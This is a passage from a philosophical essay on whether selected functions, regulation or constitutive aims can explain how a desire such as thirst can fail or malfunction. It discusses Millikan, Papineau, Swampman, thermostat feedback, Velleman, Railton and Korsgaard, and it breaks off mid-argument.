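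Nobody drew up the woman's thirst as José drew up his plan, so its function has to come from somewhere else. According to Millikan (2014), in *Naturalizing Intentionality*, past selection can give a thing the function of producing some effect in any of these ways:

- The thing's ancestors had the effect, and selection favoured them because of it.
- The thing is a copy of earlier things, and their having the effect led to the copying.
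- The thing comes from a mechanism that selection favoured for producing different things in different circumstances.

Thirst fits the first description. Ancestors who wanted water when they were dehydrated looked for it, drank, and left more descendants than those who did not want it.

But drinking also kept these ancestors alive and let them have children. Selection favoured thirst because of those later effects too, so it may seem arbitrary to say that thirst is for getting water and not for having children. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, answers that each part of a body has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce as a part. The heart's specific function is to pump, so it may still be doing all it is supposed to do if the lungs stop supplying oxygen. Similarly, a desire for water has done all it is supposed to do once water is in the body,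 even if a faulty stomach makes the water useless. One could also ask why thirst isn't for something earlier, such as moving the legs. A plausible answer is that thirst moves people in different ways on different occasions, but whenever it helped our ancestors, those movements led to water.

### Desires that no ancestor had

Papineau points out that selection has not favoured any genes for producing his desire for a new iPhone. Such desires have to get their functions in the third way, from the mechanism that produces them.

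A copying machine has the function of matching whatever someone puts in its feeder. Millikan calls this a relational function. If someone puts in a drawing that nobody has copied before, the machine acquires the function of producing that particular pattern. Similarly, a mechanism in a duckling's brain has the function of recording what the duckling's mother looks like. If the mother is called Sabatha, the resulting memory has the function of helping the duckling recognize Sabatha, and perhaps no memory has ever had that function before.

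Now suppose that a woman reads about Paris and comes to want to visit it. Her desire gets its function in four steps.

1. Selection favoured the mechanisms that form desires and act on them, because these mechanisms often led our ancestors to bring about what their desires represented.
2. The mechanisms therefore have the relational function of bringing about whatever a person's desires represent.
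3. The woman's reading leads them to produce a state that represents her visiting Paris.
4. That state therefore has the function of bringing it about that she visits Paris.

The third step is the hardest to justify. The sheet of paper in the feeder determines what counts as a match for the copying machine, but something must make the woman's new state represent Paris and not Rome. Papineau appeals to the dance honeybees use to direct one another to nectar, in which the direction of the dance shows the direction of the nectar and its duration shows the distance. Selection favoured the whole system, so a dance no bee has performed before can still have the function of sending bees to a particular place. Human thoughts also combine simpler parts, such as concepts. Papineau suggests that learning may select these parts much as evolution selects organs, by keeping those with useful effects.

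The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* tests this answer with a desire to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns and two half cabbages for breasts. Probably nobody has ever wanted this, but someone who has the concepts could. This raises a difficulty for Papineau, whose earlier work started from whole desires and beliefs and explained concepts by their role in them. He has to explain why some desires get their content directly from selection and others from the concepts that make them up.

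Even a harmful desire, such as the desire to smoke, inherits the function of getting the person to do what is desired, because selection favoured the general capacity to realize desires and not each use of it. Millikan lists the acquisition of harmful desires among the common failures of our cognitive systems, so a desire that results from one failure can itself fail by not being realized. A desire for rain tomorrow is a harder case. Millikan allows a thing to have a function that it cannot perform, but it would be odd to say that a farmer's desire for rain has failed on every dry day.

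### A broken desire and a dry tap

The illness that cuts the link between neural state N and action shows how the selected-function account differs from the causal-role account. Considered only as a cause, N has one effect in a patient and another in healthy people. On the selected-function account, N is malfunctioning in the patient. His ancestors survived partly because N caused them to go to streams and wells, so causing that behavior is N's function, and the illness prevents N from performing it. This is true however many people are ill, even if everyone is, because the number of patients today doesn't change what happened to their ancestors.

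Millikan therefore distinguishes biological norms from averages. Bigger fish eat most little fish, but being eaten is not what a little fish's body is for. On her view, good reasoning could likewise be a biological norm for humans even if people often reasoned badly, as long as it sometimes helped and cruder mechanisms usually prevented disaster when it failed. So the mistakes people make about Linda and the cards can be common and still depart from a norm.

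But functions can change. The ancestors of penguins used their forelimbs to fly, but penguins' flippers are no longer for flying. On some versions of the account, recent selection determines a thing's function. Suppose everyone has the illness for thousands of generations and nurses bring all the water. Selection would no longer favour N for sending people to water, and eventually N would lose that function. The last patients would then have no malfunction, although their brains would work exactly as the first patients' brains did. Lewis's theory has a similar problem, but its verdict could change as soon as enough people fell ill.

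A desire can also fail to perform its function without malfunctioning. If the thirsty woman walks to the kitchen and finds the tap dry, her thirst has not got her any water, but her brain has worked properly. The success of an action depends partly on the world, and in Millikan's words it is often "the world that fails us, rather than our inner systems". Her thirst also doesn't malfunction if she stays in her chair because her desire to finish the chapter is stronger.

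Suppose instead that she is healthy, has nothing better to do, knows that the tap works, and still doesn't move. Her thirst hasn't performed its function, but that alone doesn't make it defective. Nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg, as Papineau notes, and most of them have nothing wrong with them. If there is a fault, it probably lies in whatever turns her beliefs and desires into action. That mechanism's function is presumably to produce action on the strongest desire when nothing prevents it, and nothing prevented it here. So the account can explain why her inaction is a failure, but the failure may not lie in her desire.

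### Makers, ancestors and goals

Functions can come from selection, but their most familiar source is a maker's intention, which explains how José's drawing can be a plan and Joe's a map. But the maker must already have intentions, which are either desires or closely related to them. Explaining the function of desire by a maker's intention therefore leads to the regress of makers that Koons and Pruss describe.

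Koons and Pruss also consider replacing the maker with a community. A bishop in chess is supposed to move diagonally because the players follow a rule, and perhaps mental states are supposed to have certain effects because of a similar rule. But people follow a rule by believing that others will follow it and intending to do the same, so this explanation also assumes beliefs and intentions. It also doesn't cover sharks, which seem to have minds but don't take part in any games.

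Selection avoids this problem because it does not require an intention. But an effect that keeps its own cause in place is not enough for selection. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose grip on a pole lets an electric current through his body, and the current stops him from letting go. By Wright's definition, the function of his grip is to let the current through. Most of Wright's successors exclude such cases by requiring a history of selection.

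Koons and Pruss think this requirement is circular too. Selection works on things that reproduce, but no animal produces an exact copy of itself, and everything resembles its effects in some way. They argue that to tell reproduction from mere resemblance, we have to know which features are essential to an organism, and that these are almost all functions. The philosophers Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg answer a closely related charge. Biologists can trace a line of descent through the physical mechanisms of inheritance and find the stretches where selection favoured a certain effect. They can do this for hearts without first knowing what hearts are for. This seems to answer Koons and Pruss too, because genes pass from parents to offspring whatever functions the offspring's organs have.

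Gualtiero Piccinini and his colleagues define functions without any appeal to history. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini say that a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's goals. The contribution must be regular, so lucky effects don't count. If a headache sends a woman to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys her office, that doesn't give headaches the function of saving people from bombs. If an organism's goals were whatever it wanted, using this account to explain desire would be circular. Dong and Piccinini instead list four biological goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping others.

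Dong and Piccinini say that populations must pursue goals such as survival to continue existing. But a river needs rain to continue existing, and rain is not one of its goals. They therefore need to explain why survival is a goal of organisms and not just something that happens to them, without saying that organisms want to survive.

They also have to specify the conditions under which a trait should make its contribution. Koons and Pruss raise a problem here for a related view, on which functions are dispositions that help an organism survive and reproduce from now on. If the dispositions have to help in a "normal" environment, and a normal environment is one in which the species is disposed to reproduce, the definition is circular. If they have to help in the organism's actual environment, then having a mind depends on that environment still being suitable. We could then discover that it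 was suitable just by noticing that we still had minds, which is absurd.

The three sources give different results in some simple cases:

| | A maker's intention | Past selection | Contribution to goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human heart that can no longer pump | no function | for pumping | for pumping, because hearts regularly help people survive |
| The first bacterium's ability to digest a new sugar | no function | no function yet | for digesting the sugar |
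| A newly invented gadget | for what its inventor intended | for what its inventor intended, if selection explains the inventor's purposes | for what it does for its users |
| A desire to visit Paris | no function | for getting the person to Paris, through the mechanism that formed the desire | unclear, because visits to Paris do not regularly serve the four goals |

Dong and Piccinini use the bacterium to argue against selection accounts of function, since its new ability helps it from the start. The desire to visit Paris, however, is a problem for them. They can say that the capacity to form desires helps people survive, but to give each desire the function of realizing its own content, they would also need something like Millikan's relational functions.

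Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, defines functions by combining selection-style history with contributions to something like goals. A homing pigeon that is blown off course adjusts its flight and still tends to reach home. Capraru calls a condition that a system tends towards by correcting itself in this way a homestate, and avoids the word "goal" because a homestate need not be anyone's purpose. Roughly, a thing has the function of producing an effect if it exists partly because its precursors produced that effect and so helped the organisms or people they came from to reach their homestates. This definition covers both hearts and gadgets. It also makes functions depend partly on self-correction, since only systems that correct for disturbances have homestates.

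### Swampman and the accidental implant

If functions depend on history, a creature without a history has no functions. In Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. Suppose the lightning duplicates the thirsty woman. In a kitchen, her duplicate would go straight to the tap and drink. But no process of selection shaped the duplicate's brain, so if desires are states with selected functions, she does not want water.

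Many defenders of the selection account accepted this result because they thought a good theory could correct our intuitions, just as biology corrected the belief that whales are fish. Papineau explains why he became dissatisfied with this reply in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*. A student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first answered that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs or desires. But most people think cows are conscious and still eat them. If human beings are protected because they make plans and have projects, Swamppeople without beliefs or desires would lack that protection. Still, Papineau agreed that eating them would clearly be wrong.

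David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson make a similar point with brain implants. They imagine surgeons who replace damaged brain parts with silicon implants in people who can no longer form certain beliefs. The patients would care only whether the implants restored the usual roles of those beliefs. A defender of selection could reply that the implants get their functions from the technicians who designed them. So in a variation, a perfect replica of an implant forms by chance overnight, and the surgeon uses it by mistake. It would be absurd for the patient to complain that the replica had the wrong history.

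Papineau replies by comparing desire with water. People identify water by its ordinary role, as the clear, tasteless liquid they can drink, and chemists discovered that H₂O fills this role. A traveller dying of thirst would gladly drink another liquid that filled the role equally well, but this does not show that water isn't H₂O. Similarly, commonsense psychology identifies beliefs and desires by their roles, and Papineau claims that in the actual world the states that fill these roles are states with selected functions. We care about the roles, so we would care about Swamppeople and patients with accidental implants, but these cases are imaginary and don't refute a claim about the actual world. He admits that the claim would be false if many Swamppeople really existed.

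Papineau's critics may still ask why history matters, if present causes explain what people do. Papineau compares them to someone who insists that a watch is anything whose readings match the time, whoever or whatever produced it. One could define watches this way, but every actual watch has a designer, and in practice nobody can work out how one operates without asking what its parts are for. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) goes further, arguing that a history of selection is part of the nature of mental representation. Others think defenders of selection have dismissed Swampman too quickly. In *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, Richmond (2025) argues that even outlandish cases can illustrate how scientists reason, whether or not they are examples of anything scientists study.

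Papineau's reply successfully defends a claim about what desires actually are, but it is less helpful for explaining why a failed desire matters. Suppose the lightning duplicates one of the patients whose thirst no longer moves him. The duplicate has a dry mouth and sits next to a full glass of water. On the selection account, nothing in him is malfunctioning because nothing in him has a function. Yet a doctor would treat him exactly as she would the original patient, because he needs water and cannot make himself drink it. Papineau can say that no such duplicate exists, but the doctor's concern for the original patient doesn't seem to depend on that patient's ancestors either.

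### Can evolution supply the functions that minds need?

Koons and Pruss argue that functionalists need proper functions and that evolution cannot supply them. In one of their arguments, a distant ancestor called Sim is the first animal with the neural structures responsible for consciousness. On the selection account, these structures have no function in Sim and acquire one only in Sim's offspring. If a conscious mind requires structures with the right functions, Sim was not conscious but its offspring were, even though they had similar brains and behaved in much the same way. Koons and Pruss add that consciousness would then be useless, because it would make no difference to what an animal did.

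Their most elaborate argument uses two imaginary worlds. In the first, whenever an animal on a planet like Earth is about to die, it instantly moves to a distant region called the Great Grazing Ground, where it dies. A fake corpse takes its place on the planet. Nothing in the Great Grazing Ground can affect anything outside it. Evolution works on the planet as it does on Earth, so the planet's animals have minds like ours.

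The second world is exactly the same outside the Great Grazing Ground. Inside it, however, aliens rescue every animal that arrives, and the animals live and reproduce there forever. Koons and Pruss argue that there is no natural selection in this world, since no animal dies or stops reproducing. If minds require functions that come from natural selection, the animals on the planet have no minds. Whether there are minds on the planet would then depend on what the aliens do, even though nothing they do can affect the planet.

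One reply is that selection can be local. An animal that failed to find food left the planet early, and so had fewer descendants there than an animal that ate well. That helps to explain why the planet's present animals have good eyes, regardless of what happens in the Great Grazing Ground. This reply is easier to make on Capraru's account, which appeals to what helped an individual's own ancestors rather than to natural selection as such. Whatever the aliens do, the eyes of an animal on the planet have a function because its ancestors' eyes helped them to feed and reproduce there.

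The case of Sim is harder to answer this way, because Sim had no ancestors with the relevant structures. A defender of selection could avoid the problem by giving up the claim that having a mind depends on having functions.

### Roles for what desire is, selection for how it fails

On this compromise, causal roles determine what a desire is, and selection determines what counts as a malfunction. Sim's states could play the roles of mental states even if they had no purpose yet. The duplicate in the kitchen could want water. As Lewis thought, the patients' state N would be the desire for water because of its role in people generally. It would be malfunctioning because it did not do what selection favoured it for. A causal-role theorist should find this attractive, because selection is itself a causal process.

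The compromise also accepts the critic's premise that the platitudes do not mention design, and adds design from biology. Papineau seems to reject that premise. He thinks everyday psychology already treats beliefs as designed, in some sense, to track the facts, and desires as designed to produce certain results, while biology explains what being designed consists in. If he is right, the commonsense role of desire includes a purpose. But that makes his reply about Swampman harder to understand, since Swampman was supposed to fill the commonsense roles without any design.

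A more serious problem is that a state's role and its selected function may differ. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagines simple creatures called the kimu, whose only enemies, the snorf, hunt them at dawn. A mutation enables one kimu to detect red things and makes it approach them. It climbs a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and so escapes the snorf, which are bad at climbing. The mutation spreads only for this reason. Judging by what the kimu do, they want to see red things, and one would even approach a crowd of snorf if there were a red flag among them. But selection favoured their inner state because it kept them away from snorf.

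Millikan accepts that on her theory the state represents an escape from snorf and not the colour red. Papineau thinks this is a natural description of a creature whose sensitivity to red only helps it avoid danger. He adds that if the kimu could use their vision for many purposes, their visual states might represent red.

The compromise gives a different result, because it takes the content of the desire from its role. A kimu that reaches the red flag has what it wants, but its desire has not done what selection favoured it for. A kimu that stays at home on a morning when the snorf hunt on the hill does not get what it wants, but it avoids the snorf, which is the result that selection favoured. So on the compromise, a desire that p need not have the function of bringing about p. Thirst does have the function of getting us water, since our ancestors benefited from getting the water they wanted.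 For other desires, someone would have to show that the function matches the content.

Even where selection does provide a standard, it may be a weaker one than Lewis's critics hoped for. Millikan says that functions of this kind are not norms in any evaluative or prescriptive sense. Papineau writes that it has always mystified him why anybody should think biology helps with normativity. Selection still gives them a way to single out one of a thing's many effects. Lewis's critics could invent any number of patterns for a thirsty woman to depart from, but only some of thirst's effects help to explain why people have thirst.

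Having a function need not imply much about what ought to happen, as one of Millikan's examples shows. Children keep teasing their parents for things because parents occasionally give in, so on her account the teasing's function is to get parents to give in. When a parent holds out, the teasing has failed to perform its function, but few people would say that it ought to have worked.

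## What follows if a desire regulates behaviour, or is itself regulated?

Selection gives the woman's thirst a purpose through her ancestors. Another version of the rival proposal appeals instead to regulation, which is control that operates in her now. Her thirst may regulate her behaviour by setting the goal of having a drink and correcting what she does until she has one. Or something may regulate her thirst, much as evidence is said to correct a belief. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, an addict's craving may steer him skilfully to a drug even though no amount of disappointment with the drug weakens the craving.

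### A thermostat at 17 degrees

A thermostat is a simple example of a device that sets a condition and corrects towards it. Suppose someone turns the dial to 20 degrees on a winter morning when the thermometer reads 17. The device subtracts the reading from the set point, which gives an error of 3 degrees, and runs the heater at 0.5 kilowatts for each degree of error:

heater output = 0.5 × (20 − reading) = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 kilowatts

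The heater gives less heat as the room warms up and the error shrinks, and more if someone opens a window and the room cools. Engineers call the 3 degrees an "error", but they mean only that the room is that far below the set temperature. Nobody has made a mistake, and no part of the device is faulty.

Thirst seems to control behaviour in a similar way. If the woman finds the tap dry, she may open the fridge, and if the fridge is empty, she may knock on a neighbour's door. Her movements vary with the obstacles, and they stop once she has had a drink. But when engineers line a river's bank with concrete, no part of the river detects the concrete and finds another way to the soil. So the critic's comparison between a desire and a river's tendency to erode its bank looks too crude.

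A regulated system can also fail to reach the condition it is set for. Suppose it is 2 degrees outside and the room loses 0.1 kilowatts for each degree it is warmer than the outdoor air. At 17 degrees it loses 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 kilowatts, which is what the heater supplies at that temperature, so it stays at 17. If a draught cools it to 14, the heater supplies 3 kilowatts and the room warms up again, but only to 17.

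Is the device aiming at 20 and missing, or aiming at 17 and succeeding? The formula does not settle this, because we can rewrite it:

0.5 × (20 − reading) = 1.5 + 0.5 × (17 − reading)

The left side describes a device that corrects towards 20, and the right side describes one that supplies a steady 1.5 kilowatts and corrects towards 17. Both devices give the same output for every reading, so they are as hard to tell apart by their behaviour as Kripke's multiplier and nultiplier. Someone who opens the device may find a part that moves with the dial, which is a reason to prefer the description that uses 20. But that part is only another cause of what the heater does. The dial has "20" printed on it because the manufacturer wanted people to be able to heat rooms to 20 degrees.

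### Connecting the thermostat to an air conditioner

Now an electrician disconnects the heater and connects the same control unit to an air conditioner. The air conditioner removes 0.5 kilowatts of heat for each degree the reading is below 20, so it removes 1.5 kilowatts at 17 degrees and 3 kilowatts at 14. Nothing inside the control unit has changed, but the system now pushes the room away from 20 degrees, and pushes harder the colder the room gets.

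It is no longer obvious what the device aims at. Judging by the control unit alone, it still aims at 20 degrees, but judging by what happens to the room, it aims at making the room as cold as possible, or at nothing. The householder will say that it is supposed to keep the room at 20 and that the electrician made a mistake. A butcher who had ordered the same arrangement for a cold store might be satisfied. The machine does the same thing for both of them, so the difference in what it ought to do comes from what they want. This is not a problem for thermostats, but if a person's desires also needed somebody else's desires to determine what they aim at, the regress of makers would return.

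Lewis could answer part of this. The causal roles in his theory are wide, so he can say that when the electrician rewired the unit, its inner state stopped playing the role of keeping a room at 20 degrees. This describes sensibly what the state does, but it makes failure harder to describe. Suppose an injury has crossed the connections between a woman's thirst and her movement, so that the thirstier she is, the more steadily she walks away from water. If we consider only the feedback in her, her state seems to set the condition of being far from water, and she is meeting it very well. To say that she wants water and that something has gone wrong, we have to add that the same state leads other people to water, or that selection favoured it because it led her ancestors there.

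### Beliefs and their correction

Philosophers who think that something regulates desires usually take belief as their model. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (1996) observes that believing, assuming and imagining all involve regarding a proposition as true, which he calls accepting it. A detective may assume that the butler is guilty, a novelist may imagine it, and a policeman may believe it. According to Velleman, these attitudes differ in their aims. The detective accepts the proposition to explore a possibility, the novelist to stimulate or satisfy wishes in fantasy, and the policeman to get the truth right. The policeman's aim is constitutive of belief, meaning that an attitude must have it to be a belief.

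Velleman allows the aim of belief to belong to a person's cognitive faculties rather than to the person. A state can then be a belief because the mechanisms that form, sustain and revise it are performing their function of tracking the truth. This explains how someone can hold a belief without caring whether it is true. For example, a man who would rather think that his job is safe may avoid the newspaper and talk only to cheerful colleagues. He has to manage what he hears because his faculties would respond to bad news.

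On this account, a belief can miss its aim. If the water company has shut off the supply, the thirsty woman's belief that the tap works is false, even though her faculties are working properly. When she turns the tap and nothing comes out, she stops believing that it works. If she had only been imagining a working tap, she could have gone on imagining it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* describes the common view that beliefs may fail to be true but cannot fail to aim at truth. This avoids Lindeman's problem about kinds with no bad members, because having the aim makes a state a belief and achieving it makes the belief successful.

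It is harder to say how much regulation a belief needs. *Is There an 'Ought' in Belief?* (Toribio 2013) explains a dilemma from the philosopher Nishi Shah. Wishful thinking produces beliefs, so the regulation must be weak enough to let wishes influence them. But weak regulation does not explain why the woman, when she asks herself whether to believe that the tap works, can treat only evidence about the tap as relevant. Shah's solution is that the concept of belief includes a norm that one should believe something only if it is true. Velleman later joined him in defending this solution.

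Toribio replies that a norm of truth for belief also fails to explain why people cannot knowingly believe falsehoods, because people can knowingly assert falsehoods even if a similar norm governs assertion.

### Catching a glass

Velleman thinks that action has a constitutive aim too. Suppose a child accidentally knocks a glass off a table, and a man's hand shoots out and catches it before he fully realises that it is falling. Later an older child holds up the glass and calls "Here, catch!", and he catches it deliberately. Both times he wants to save the glass, and both times his eyes guide his hand. So neither his desire nor the feedback between eye and hand explains why only the deliberate catch is an action in the full sense. What the reflex lacks, in Velleman's view, is conscious control, which works like this:

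1. The man has an inclination to be in conscious control of what he does. It keeps his other motives from moving him until he accepts that he is going to catch the glass.
2. Once he accepts this, the same inclination gives him a further motive to catch it, because catching it is what he has accepted that he will do.
3. He therefore catches the glass after he knows that he is going to, and because he knows it.

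In 1996 Velleman called the aim autonomy. In his later work he describes it as self-understanding, and Katsafanas reports the view that agents aim at this in every action. An agent achieves this aim if he does what makes sense to him.

Suppose the woman has accepted that she is about to go to the kitchen, but then stays in her chair. She has missed the aim, since she isn't doing what she thought she was about to do, and she may well be baffled. But if she thinks of herself as someone who never gets up for a drink, staying put may make perfect sense to her. Whether she has missed the aim depends on how she understands herself, and her desire for water doesn't settle it by itself.

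In *Are intelligible agents square?*, Rees (2014) denies that action has the aim of making sense to the agent, on the ground that people can deliberately act in ways that fit neither their own conception of themselves nor anyone else's. Velleman's example of a chess player suggests a reply. A player who wants to lose to a sensitive eight-year-old still has to pursue the object of the game, however feebly, or he is no longer playing. Perhaps people who deliberately act out of character likewise still have the aim of making sense to themselves, while also wanting to frustrate it. But the more thoroughly they frustrate it, the less reason there is to think that it controls what they do.

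### Learning what to want

The philosopher Peter Railton applies the idea of regulation to desire itself, in a chapter of *The Nature of Desire*, edited by Lauria and Deonna (2017). He discusses a young lawyer who wants to become a partner in a leading firm, but gradually stops wanting it as she finds out what the life is like. Followers of Hume would say that only her beliefs have improved. She wanted a satisfying life all along, and she has learned that partnership is not a means to one. Railton thinks that people can also learn what to want for its own sake. In his model, a desire that p has three parts:

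1. a favourable feeling towards p, which may be strong or weak;
2. an expectation that p will be satisfying or beneficial and a motivation to bring it about, both of which the feeling produces and regulates;
3. a disposition of the feeling to grow stronger or weaker as experience exceeds or disappoints the expectation.

The model therefore includes both kinds of regulation. The feeling regulates motivation, and experience regulates the feeling.

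Some of Railton's evidence comes from research on motivation. Experimenters kept dogs' stomachs full through a feeding tube, and the dogs still wanted to eat when offered food. So wanting to eat is more than the correction of a food shortage, contrary to what a simple comparison with a thermostat would suggest. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking something from wanting it. Liking normally leads to wanting, but some addicts go on craving a drug that no longer gives them any pleasure. This supports Railton's claim that feeling and motivation are distinct. But it also raises a doubt about his model, because most people would say that such an addict still desires the drug.

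A simple rule of a kind common in learning theory shows how experience might correct the lawyer's feeling. Let L measure how much she likes the prospect of life at the firm, and let R measure how satisfying each year there turns out to be. At the end of the year her liking changes as follows:

new L = L + 0.25 × (R − L)

If L starts at 8 and each year is worth 4, L falls to 7, then 6.25, then about 5.7, and keeps approaching 4. The thermostat reduces the difference between the room and the set point by changing the room, whereas this rule reduces the difference between what the lawyer expects and what she gets by changing her liking.

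Railton thinks a desire can go wrong in two ways. Feeling can fail to control motivation, as in addiction and weakness of will, or it can be out of proportion to a thing's actual value, as when people prefer a trivial pleasure now to something much better later. The woman in the chair might show weakness of will, if the prospect of water attracts her but the attraction doesn't motivate her. The fault would then lie within her desire, in the link between feeling and motivation.

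Railton says that desire is "built" to guide action by values and to learn about values from the results, and he describes these as aims in the evolutionary sense. So the standard that makes the broken link a fault seems to come from selection, as it did for Millikan and Papineau. The other kind of fault depends on the idea of actual value. Suppose the lawyer starts taking a pill every morning that makes the dullest meeting delightful. R rises to 8, her liking recovers, and the difference between them disappears. The pill has made her desire correct if a desire only has to match experience. But Railton intends that it match what is really worth having, and by that standard the feedback between experience and feeling may help her discover what is valuable, but it does not make anything valuable.

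### Feedback, or something more?

Any attempt to derive evaluative standards from regulation faces a similar difficulty. If regulation is only feedback, it is one more pattern of causes and effects, and the critic's argument against Lewis applies to it too. For example, when rain raises the level of a lake that drains into a stream, more water flows out, and when the level drops, less flows out, so the lake keeps returning to roughly the same height. This is feedback, but if the lake dries up in a drought, it has not failed at anything.

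The thermostat detects the temperature, but no part of the lake detects the water level. It is hard, though, to say what detection is without assuming a standard. Suppose a thermometer reads 17 degrees when the air in the room is at 19. The reading is wrong if the thermometer is supposed to indicate the air temperature. If it isn't supposed to indicate anything, we can say only that the reading is two degrees below the air temperature. It may exactly match the temperature of the wall behind the thermometer.

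Adding more feedback does not help explain evaluative standards. Someone could fit an alarm that rings whenever the heater fails to respond to a cold room, and call the heater faulty whenever it rings. Similarly, the woman may notice that she is still sitting there and scold herself. But an alarm can ring when the heater is working well, or stay silent when it isn't. To call the alarm faulty, we would need another alarm or a different kind of standard.

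So perhaps regulation is more than feedback. Glüer and Wikforss (2013), in *Aiming at Truth*, point out that in Velleman's later writing, the mechanisms that regulate a belief must have been designed to track the truth. It is not enough that they adjust the belief to the evidence. Velleman needs this condition because a biased belief may be as unresponsive to evidence as a fantasy. He says that the bias has diverted the belief from the truth, which makes sense only if the mechanisms behind it were designed to track the truth. Glüer and Wikforss object that this allows beliefs to be too unresponsive to evidence.

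An appeal to design also makes beliefs depend on history. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a handout for a philosophy seminar, describes a world that came into existence only 15 years ago. Its creatures clearly seem to have beliefs, but nothing has designed their faculties to track the truth. Velleman could deny that they have beliefs, as some defenders of selection-based theories deny that Swampman does. Either way, design now provides the standard, and regulation is just what the faculties are designed to do.

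Putting a norm into the definition of belief or action provides a standard more directly, but then the definition contains what it was meant to explain. A review of Velleman's *How We Get Along* (2009) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that if norms puzzle us, finding them inside psychology makes psychology puzzling too. Papineau's *There Are No Norms of Belief* (2013) argues that there are no such norms to explain. Papineau accepts that there are valid prescriptions about what to believe, but thinks they come from more general considerations, such as moral or personal value.

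Velleman and Shah suggest a solution in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005). They say that whether someone has the goal of accepting only truths is a plainly descriptive matter, yet having the goal creates a criterion of success. This is right about people's ordinary goals. If a man means to ring his sister and reaches a stranger, he has failed by his own criterion, and we can find out whom he meant to ring without deciding whom he ought to ring. Whether such a criterion gives anyone a reason is a separate question, and the philosopher Matthew Silverstein has criticised constitutive aims on this point.

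But a goal of this kind is an intention or a desire, so although it may help to explain standards for belief, it can't explain the standards for desire without circularity. Even belief does not fit the model well. Velleman and Shah admit that perception produces many beliefs without the believer having any goal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from David Owens, who compares believing with guessing. A quiz contestant can decide when to guess by weighing getting the answer right against a prize for answering quickly, but nobody can decide what to believe by weighing truth against a prize.

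### Does commonsense psychology already describe regulation?

The critic's fourth premise was that the platitudes of commonsense psychology do not mention design or regulation. They may not use those words, but nearly everyone accepts that if a plan fails, a person who still wants the thing will tend to try another way. Hume describes this tendency in a passage that Railton quotes, where he says that desire makes us "cast our view on every side" for whatever is connected to its object as cause or effect, and that our actions vary with our reasoning.

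Much of this already follows from the toy theory with three platitudes:

1. The woman turns the tap and nothing comes out. This is plain to see, so by clause 1 she tends to come to believe it.
2. She is still without water, so by clause 2 she tends to go on wanting a drink.
3. If she believes that opening the fridge will get her a drink, then by clause 3 she tends to open it.

The theory needs two more platitudes, that people tend to stop believing what they can see to be false and that drinking removes thirst. With these additions, it describes a loop that sends a thirsty person from one source of water to the next until she has drunk. The theory describes regulation without using the term, as the formula for the heater does.

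Common sense also seems to include the idea that beliefs and desires are themselves corrected. Glüer and Wikforss think belief's sensitivity to evidence is part of the causal role that a theorist can extract from everyday explanations in the way Lewis and Davidson proposed. They hope to define belief by this sensitivity and by the reasons beliefs provide for actions and further beliefs, without adding a norm or a purpose. Railton remarks that we can talk of learning "the hard way" what to seek and whom to trust without offending common sense.

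If regulation is feedback, the fourth premise is false. A critic who complains that Lewis left out regulation must therefore mean something more than feedback, and has to say what it is. If the missing element is design, the objection is about design rather than regulation. If it is a norm, the critic must explain where the norm comes from, which is what Lewis's theory was supposed to explain.

The argument's conclusion can still hold without this premise, because feedback alone doesn't yield an ought fact. The feedback loop explains why people who want water usually get some, even when the tap is dry. But the woman in the chair hasn't got up, so she hasn't found a dry tap or an empty fridge. The enlarged theory implies that she is an exception to a pattern of correction, much as clause 3 implied that she was an exception to a tendency. A heater that stays off at 17 degrees is also an exception,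 and we call it broken because someone installed it to warm the room.

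## Does having a function or an aim give anyone a reason?

Suppose Millikan and Papineau are right, and the function of the woman's thirst is to get her water. If she stays in her chair, some part of her mind may have failed to perform its function. This leaves open whether she has a reason to get up. Constitutivists need an answer to questions like this because they hope to derive reasons from what agents or actions are for. Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, examines three ways of doing so and argues that none works without help.

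Constitutivists think that the function or aim of agency could end a chain of questions about what to do, as a ladder's function can end a chain of questions about how to build it. Someone building a ladder may ask why it should have rungs, and the answer is that nobody could climb it otherwise. If he then asks why people should be able to climb it, we can only tell him that this is what a ladder is for. But constitutivists must describe agency without mentioning reasons, or their explanation of reasons will be circular.

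### If a function is what a thing does

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard identifies a thing's function with its characteristic activity. A house is anything organized so that it can shelter people, whatever its builder had in mind. This kind of function requires neither a designer nor a history, so it resembles a causal role. Korsgaard says the function of action is self-constitution, or making oneself the unified author of what one does. In an example from the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), a thirsty horse can rely on instinct, but a thirsty woman can step back from her thirst and ask whether to act on it. She has to choose a principle, and acting on it makes the act her own. Korsgaard argues that every rational agent must be able to accept the principle, and derives morality from this requirement.

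Silverstein does not dispute this account of action, but thinks it runs into the problem Lindeman raised, because a kind defined by what its members do has no bad members. Aristotle accepted this conclusion about eyes, and called a blind eye an eye in name only. Likewise, behaviour that does nothing to unify its agent would not be an action, so it could not be a bad one.

Korsgaard replies that actions can unify their agents to a greater or lesser degree, and that a less successful action is to that extent less of an action. Silverstein objects, much as Lindeman did to minimum standards, that a bad action then partly escapes the standard by which it is bad. Some simple arithmetic illustrates the problem. Suppose that a piece of behaviour meets the standard to degree d, so that it falls short by 1 − d, and that the standard applies to it only to degree d. If we measure the force of a criticism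 by multiplying the two, we get:

force of criticism = d × (1 − d)

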